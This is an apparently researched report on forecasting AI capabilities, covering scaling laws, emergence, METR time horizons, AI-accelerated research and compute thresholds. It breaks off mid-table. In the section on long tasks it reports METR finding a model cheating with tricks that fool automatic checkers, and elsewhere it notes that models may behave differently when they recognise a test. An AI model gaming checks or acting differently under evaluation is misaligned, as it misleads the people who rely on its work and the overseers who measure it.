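OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a test of the method on what was then a leading model. OpenAI used a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that remains however much compute is added. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute implies that each of those models used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training run began, without using any partial results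 from that run. The actual loss, measured on internal company code that was not in the training data, was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the negative of the average logarithm of the pass rate fell approximately as a power law in compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered a prediction for each group before GPT-4's training finished. It reported that its predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

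The GPT-4 predictions are good evidence that a careful developer can predict some of a large model's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They are weaker evidence that dangerous or surprising skills can be predicted. The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate, so it excludes the problems on which a large model would bring the greatest change. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work, because the report omits GPT-4's size and training compute and shows the smaller models' compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

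OpenAI used a task called Hindsight Neglect to show that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition for tasks on which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, even if the bet lost through bad luck. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, and GPT-4 would have done worse still if the trend had continued, but it did much better than its predecessors.

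Forecasters who had no small models to work from also had trouble. In 2021, a group of 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, would be 63.4 percent in June 2023. Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent by March 2022, and GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent a year later. OpenAI published no advance prediction for MMLU, so we can't tell whether its method would have done better.

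### Why low loss does not settle whether a model can do a task

A model with a lower loss predicts text better on average. Three steps lie between that and answering a given question correctly, and at each one the improvement can fail to carry over.

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with any one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is part of the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.5, the probability it gives to the correct digit rises from 5 to 61 percent, but its overall loss falls by only 0.00025. Two models with the same overall loss can therefore have quite different skills.

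A model's score on a multiple-choice test may not rise even when the model gives the right answers a higher probability. The model's choice is normally the option to which it gives the highest probability. A small model might give the right answer 20 percent and the best wrong answer 15 percent, with the rest spread over other possible text. A larger model might give them 35 and 45 percent, and so get the question wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, conclude that this is why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change, which can't be worked out from the overall loss.

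Finally, many tasks need a long answer that is right throughout. If a model must produce a particular sequence of tokens, and its chance of getting each one right is the same and independent of the others, the chance of a correct answer is the chance for one token raised to the power of the answer's length:

| Chance of getting each token right | 10-token answer | 50-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | about 0 |
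| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

Real answers leave more room for error because different wordings can be correct and a model can sometimes fix its mistakes. But the table shows how steady progress on single tokens can look like no progress on a long task, followed by a jump.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured the error that comes from converting a model's loss into accuracy. They isolated this error by giving a standard S-shaped formula the true loss that each model would later reach. The formula was wrong by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks. Because scores do not vary much among models of this size, even a simple guess can have a small error. On MMLU, the formula's average error was 3.6 points, while always guessing the average score from earlier models would have given an error of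 3.9.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size score no better than chance and larger ones do much better. They called such abilities emergent. If new abilities do appear without warning, testing small models is a poor way to predict what a large one will do.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the task. In the table above, a score that counts only perfect 50-token answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the chance of getting each token right improves gradually. Researchers who measure the chance per token can anticipate the improvement. OpenAI's use of the logarithm of the pass rate has a similar advantage, because logarithms turn a product of many probabilities into a sum.

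This reply explains some sudden abilities but not all of them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work by Zhao and colleagues in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent". A smoother score also solves only part of the forecaster's problem, because people who use or misuse a model care whether the whole answer works. To predict that, a forecaster has to convert the smooth score back into the abrupt one, which magnifies errors. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, it will get 35 percent of ten-token answers right. A forecaster who put the chance per token at 88 percent would predict 28 percent, and one who put it at 92 percent would predict 43 percent.

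Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such predictions work when a model has to write out its own solution. They used the Pythia family, eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two sets of mathematics questions. They tried to predict the results of the model trained with the most compute, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, from those trained with less. On grade-school problems, predictions from compute alone became reliable only when the data included a model within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts per problem, that model had to be within about a factor of 30.

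They also tried predicting from the probability that each model gave to a correct reference solution. The constants in that formula stabilized much earlier, with data from models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target. The predictions were about as accurate as the others, so a more stable formula doesn't necessarily predict better. OpenAI extrapolated over a factor of a thousand, which is further than worked here. This may be because OpenAI controlled how it trained its small models, or because it excluded the hardest problems. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

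### How often scores follow a smooth curve

Successful examples don't show how often such predictions work. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho used results from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. On only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, did scores improve smoothly and predictably, following a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

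The results also depended on seemingly harmless choices. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure their losses on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web pages, one of two collections of training text seemed to give better results on CoQA, a question-answering task. When they measured it on computer code, the other seemed better. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both groups had used. On one, CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one group's data but followed a clean curve in the other's.

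The 39 percent figure counts tasks whose scores fit a particular shape, which is not quite the same as counting successful forecasts. A different curve might still predict a task whose scores jump suddenly, and a task that fits well might stop fitting at larger model sizes. The sample also comes from one set of experiments, and Lourie and colleagues warn that the two projects they used may share biases. Still, the tasks were popular and nobody had picked them for being hard to predict, so a forecaster should not assume that a new task will scale smoothly.

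### Better ways to predict scores

Several groups have since tried to improve on average loss as a predictor. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give the model a solution written by an expert and record its predictions at every token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the important steps when it sees them. The researchers calculate 80 candidate measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, and select one whose early values predict its later values well.

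They tested this on copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of its training. Using only copies from the first eighteenth of the run, they predicted the model's final scores on ten benchmarks. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when they predicted from loss and 5.5 from compute. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, but it avoided the large errors of the other two methods. Because all the copies came from one training run, the test doesn't show that a small model can be used to predict the scores of a different, larger one. The benchmarks were also multiple-choice tests, not long tasks in which a model uses tools.

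Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to do the forecasting, using the records of 144 earlier training runs. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped formula, even though the formula was given the future loss. But the network needs a model's scores from the first 20 percent of its training run, so it can't make a forecast before the run starts.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, asked why small models are so often misleading. A training run has many settings, such as how quickly the parameters change, and they found that small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law. With 256 combinations, they found one using models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, and it correctly predicted the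 loss of a model with 268 million. It was unreliable for still larger models, because repeating the fit with different samples of runs gave very different values for the loss that remains at unlimited size, the same constant that the original Chinchilla fit got wrong.

The 2026 study also helps explain the mixed results on tasks. It cites evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their size and design differ. A developer can therefore use small models to choose a better design without knowing which skills it will bring. This relationship no longer holds when the data changes, so predicting the effect of new training data is much harder, and developers change their data often.

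In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the scores developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the score of one particular model. Their estimates include the fine-tuning that normally follows initial training. Using data from about 7,000 models, they estimate the score that 98 percent of models fall below at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on difficult mathematics problems and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

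They then drew the line from one period's models and checked it against the next period's, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98. A 2-point error could still mean twice as many models above the line as intended. Over all six benchmarks, the curved line had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. In mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising. The comparison covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it does not test predictions for a model larger than any before it.

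### The forecasts for early 2026

Outsiders who don't know a model's training compute have to base their forecasts on something else. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) adapts the "observational" scaling laws proposed in 2024 by Ruan and colleagues, who used the scores of existing public models instead of training their own. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single underlying number for each model accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in scores across benchmarks. A forecaster can project that number and then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into a score on a particular test.

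Pimpale and colleagues compared six versions of this method on 38 models, each time using older models to predict newer ones. The best version used release date to predict the general number, then used that number to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Replacing the general number with a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. Predicting the score directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. These comparisons involve only a few record-setting models, so the ranking of the versions is uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Chatbot Arena version because ratings were available for nearly all leading models.

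In February 2025 they used it to predict scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, in which an AI agent must fix real software faults. Scores depend heavily on the agent's scaffold, the surrounding program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems with their own simple scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one. They therefore forecast 54 percent for simple scaffolds and 87 percent for the best available.

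Anthropic reported a score of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for the best systems was about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had expected it to be too low, because they had not allowed for models that use more compute to reason before they answer. The result is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead, but errors look smaller as an S-shaped curve nears its ceiling. If the curve started from 62 percent when they made the forecast, a score of 81 percent means the field was nearly four months behind the forecast. The method also assumes that a perfect agent would score 100 percent, which would be wrong if any of the test problems had faulty answers.

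The 33-point gap between the two forecasts matters as much as the accuracy of either. It came from work that people can do on a scaffold after training ends, which no prediction from training compute or loss includes. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the gap was only 11 points (55 and 66 percent), probably because fewer people had tried to improve the scaffolds, Pimpale and colleagues thought. Some forecasters now track the length of task that an agent can complete, or an index that combines many tests, to avoid relying on single benchmarks.

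### Predicting behaviour

Besides a model's skills, regulators care about its tendencies, such as repeating falsehoods or behaving differently during a test. An early projection of such a tendency used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that larger models generally gave less truthful answers, which suggested that scaling up would make the problem worse.

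Chinchilla later provided a test of that projection. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered 43.6 percent of the questions truthfully, against 29.5 percent for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as evidence that better modelling of text can make a model more truthful. But Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so the result fits a trend in which larger models are less truthful. In earlier models, size, compute and accuracy at predicting text had all increased together. Chinchilla was smaller than Gopher, used the same compute and predicted text better, so projections from these three measures would have differed, and only the one from size would have correctly predicted that Chinchilla would be more truthful.

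A model's awareness of being tested would be even harder to project, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. This makes the measurements needed for any projection unreliable.

### What a regulator could learn before a training run

If the developer cooperates, a regulator could learn the planned training compute and get a reasonable estimate of the final loss from a series of well-tuned small models trained on the same data. Those models can also help predict performance on tasks that they already solve some of the time. These predictions are most reliable when the largest of the small models has at least a hundredth of the planned compute. Records of public models can add a rough idea of the scores that other developers have reached with similar compute.

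A regulator who knows only the size of a cluster could learn much less. Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute but scored 60.0 and 67.6 percent on MMLU. Compute also doesn't reflect the choice of data, later fine-tuning or the scaffold. It is useful for choosing which projects to examine, but a poor basis for judging their models without an examination.

Neither kind of regulator could rule out that a large model has a skill on which every small model scores zero. This is a serious gap for tasks such as designing a weapon or breaking into a secure network, where success depends on getting many steps right. Testing parts of the task separately might give some warning, as measuring single tokens does in the table above, but only if the testers know which parts matter.

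Regulators could at least make the forecasts easier to check. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs and hoped that this would become a common goal. A rule could require developers to deposit such predictions with a regulator, along with the small-model results they are based on. Large misses would show where the methods fail. The rule could also require a second forecast partway through training, when the methods of Patel and Hu and their colleagues can be used and the developer can still stop the run.

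## The length of tasks AI agents can complete

Benchmark scores are hard to compare over time because researchers replace each test with a harder one once it becomes too easy for models. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced a measure that puts very different models on one scale. Its researchers time people on a wide range of tasks, then work out the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. They call this length the model's 50 percent time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of time horizons against release dates the most famous chart in AI.

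### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.

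METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.

METR then gives the model tools, runs it six times on each task, and has people review any runs that look like cheating. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

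P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, since P is one half when t equals h, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58 and the following chances of success:

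| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a five-hour horizon still fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks. These rates are averages over tasks that differ a lot. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

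The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the task, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. They would need longer than someone who already knew the project.

To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

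### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues published the first results, finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model of February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. If the trend continued from there, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in early 2028 and a 160-hour working month in the spring of 2029. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, but exponential growth fitted the data much better. It did not use an S-curve because the data showed no sign of slowing, and without such a sign a forecaster can only guess the level at which the curve will flatten.

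In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The doubling time over the whole period remained 196 days, but it got shorter for recent years:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
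|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The new figure for 2019 onwards uses the old estimates for models older than GPT-4.)

METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised chart measures a slightly different quantity. But growth in recent years is also faster on the older tasks, so the change of tasks can't be the only reason for the faster growth.

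In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. This lowered its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, from about 14.5 hours to about 12. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The current figures come from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's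 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

The update also reports that models did poorly on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

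### Comparing the projections with the result

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from that model's 60 minutes, three growth rates give very different horizons for Astra:

| Doubling time | Projected horizon, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 6 hours |
| 122 days | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 76 hours |

METR's new result of about 40 hours is more than six times the projection from a doubling every 207 days. That rate is close to the long-run doubling time of seven months that METR published in March 2025, so a forecast based on that trend was much too low. METR later gave an interval of 162 to 223 days for its original series, but even a doubling every 162 days gives only 11 hours, so statistical error in the rate doesn't explain the miss.

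The faster rates did better, and one of them was public almost from the start. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that growth may have accelerated in 2024. Their fit to models from 2024 and 2025 alone gave a doubling roughly every four months, which is about the 122-day rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days so far that year, which gives a horizon of 17 hours by September 2026. METR published its 131-day and 89-day rates in January 2026.

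A fairer test of the January rates starts with Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured at the time. Its horizon on the revised tasks was 320 minutes. Nine months later, the projected horizon is 48 hours at the 89-day rate, 24 hours at the 131-day rate and 15 hours at the 196-day rate. The fastest rate comes closest to 40 hours. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the 89-day projection could be from 26 to 110 hours, and the 131-day projection could be as high as 54 hours.

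The change in tasks adds to this uncertainty. The January revision raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent. If the November revision raised Astra's by the same percentage, its estimate on the old tasks would have been about 26 hours, close to the projection from a four-month doubling time. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the doubling time was shorter than seven months, but it doesn't show whether it was closer to three months or four.

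Individual forecasters also misjudged the change of pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September, a doubling every 3.6 months gives about 85 hours at the end of December, well above Cotra's first forecast and a little below the second.

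Some people expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours.

### Few long tasks, and models that cheat

An agent's horizon is easiest to measure when the agent solves many of the test tasks and fails many others. By early 2026, few tasks remained that the best models failed. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a set that included 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's 95 percent interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

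METR has responded by adding longer tasks, as it did in January and November. The longer tasks help with the missing upper limit, but they make the human times less reliable. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Lee calculated that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and an experienced programmer might have to leave a job to do it.

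Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans don't always affect the trend. If every estimate is twice the true value, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But if only the long tasks have inflated estimates, the newest models' horizons rise more than those of older models, and growth looks faster than it is.

It is also unclear what counts as a very long task. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because many people could share them. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months can be divided in a similar way, while fixing one bug usually can't. Agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore keep much larger projects going by splitting them up, and the horizon would stop being a useful measure of what the agents can do. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because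 dividing a six-month project into clean pieces might take two months.

Another problem is that a model can get credit for a task without doing it as intended. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found behaviour it classified as cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The two figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the current rate.

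Counting cheating as failure is the more sensible rule for measuring useful work, since an employer who asked for a working program wouldn't accept a trick that fools the checker. Still, the 11.3-hour estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and METR's reviewers can't observe what it would have done without cheating.

### Tasks with checkable answers

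METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score, while much real work lacks both. Such tasks also suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so agents may be improving fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. METR has reported that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. But METR says that horizons in other fields also grow exponentially, though from different levels.

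OpenAI has since published results from its own researchers' work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from March to October as follows:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

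*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do. Naam (2026) estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. According to Naam, the OpenAI figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

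The choice of success rate explains part of this disagreement. If the groups of tasks are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, one can draw a rough logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, but the 80 percent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The exact values mean little, because each curve rests on two points and the 80 percent horizon lies far outside the data. But the pattern makes sense if agents began to succeed at some long tasks while still failing many short ones. Forecasts based on the 50 percent horizon would then show rapid growth even though the length of tasks that agents complete reliably had barely increased.

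METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because its 50 and 80 percent horizons have done so. It doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, since that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. On the curve above for Claude Opus 4.5, 99 percent success would correspond to tasks of about seven seconds.

OpenAI's figures also have a weakness, because they depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. If researchers assign harder tasks as models improve, the success rate rises more slowly than the models' ability. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, notes that OpenAI itself gave this warning. METR avoids this problem by using a fixed set of tasks, so its results are better for measuring growth. Company data are more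 useful for estimating how much work agents can take over.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and longer-range forecasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers a check that doesn't depend on timing people. Because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, it can combine results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, even if the model was tested on only some of them. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report.

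According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon among the models METR has tested. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points means one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's latest rate and well below seven months. This suggests that the recent pace isn't peculiar to METR's tasks, but the support isn't fully independent, because the ratio was fitted to METR's own results and most benchmarks also use checkable answers.

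Forecasts of larger changes are harder to score. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the leaders of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over much of AI research. Naam writes that its chart, on a scale like METR's, had models completing tasks several months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027. A working week is well short of that. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) uses METR's findings at Anthropic to put the use of AI to speed up AI research several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may have been roughly right about the speed of research but overestimated the task length needed to reach it, or one of the two measurements may be misleading.

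After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) supports the direction of this change but puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, lower than the project's estimate.

Broad panels of experts have also moved their forecasts earlier, by amounts that depend on the question. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 between two surveys a year apart. The new date is still 69 years later than the one the same researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task. Changing only the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

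Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to prepare for several possible futures and to agree in advance on which events would make them revise their plans. One such event is an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from one working week to four in about seven months. A government that used this event as a trigger would need to specify the success rate, since the 80 percent horizon would reach four weeks much later.

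### How AI-assisted research could speed up the trend

If AI agents help to develop better agents, each improvement can make the next one come sooner. Suppose the horizon takes 110 days to double and every later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings then take 716 days instead of 1,100. If this pattern continued, the horizon would become infinite after 1,100 days, so the assumption has to fail at some point. METR found that this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, was a poor fit for data up to March 2025. However, agents did little of the research then, so a modest speedup from them would have been hard to detect.

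The best evidence for such an effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR's best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Without it, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier.

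METR based part of this conclusion on Anthropic's internal capability index, which began to rise about twice as steeply around October 2025. The index included three models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could instead suggest that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying rate stayed the same.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR ruled out increased computing power as the explanation, and thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not kept it going. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam also notes that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors, which is usually easier than advancing the state of the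 art. Epoch's index for the whole industry shows much less acceleration, if any, than Anthropic's does. Outsiders can't determine the cause because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The parts of research that agents don't speed up may also limit overall progress. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. Choosing what to try still seems to be human work, which is consistent with the weak results on METR's evaluation-design task. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, though one pre-training researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas.

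Another METR experiment measured the return on money spent on research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR measured it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5 percent faster. Agents could therefore compete with people on small improvements but not on larger ones. However, the training was already highly optimised, and newer models might do better.

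### How slower growth in compute could bend it down

Training compute grew about fivefold a year while the horizon was growing. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If the horizon depended only on training compute, through a power law, and compute growth slowed to 2.5x a year (the current growth in chip supply), the doubling time would lengthen to about 6.3 months. The real slowdown could be smaller because better algorithms also lengthen the horizon, or larger because researchers need compute for the experiments that produce those algorithms.

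Slower growth in the compute used for reinforcement learning may slow the trend for a similar reason. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's compute, the developer could scale it up much faster than the total. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If the move to reasoning models caused much of the recent acceleration, part of that acceleration may have been a one-time gain.

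Faster research could make up for slower growth in compute for several years, keeping the line on METR's chart straight. After that, the trend might speed up or slow down. The time horizon alone would give little warning of the change, so a forecaster also needs to know how much compute developers use and how much of their research is done by AI agents.

Anthropic has tied some of its safety measures to the speed of research. Before AI assistance lets it make two years of progress in one year, it plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything inside its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's central estimate two months later was close to the threshold, with a range that extended well above and below it. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had already passed it. To enforce a limit like this, a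 regulator would need access to unreleased models and internal research records, because inspecting the company's chips would not show how fast its research was moving.

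## Legal thresholds set in training compute

A limit on the speed of research, like the one Anthropic set for itself, is hard for outsiders to check. Legislators have mostly chosen a simpler threshold, a number of FLOP above which the developer of a model has extra duties. Because that number stays the same while models change, it relies on a forecast that the most dangerous models will still be above the threshold and that models below it will stay safe enough to exempt from those duties.

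### What the thresholds trigger

| Law | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
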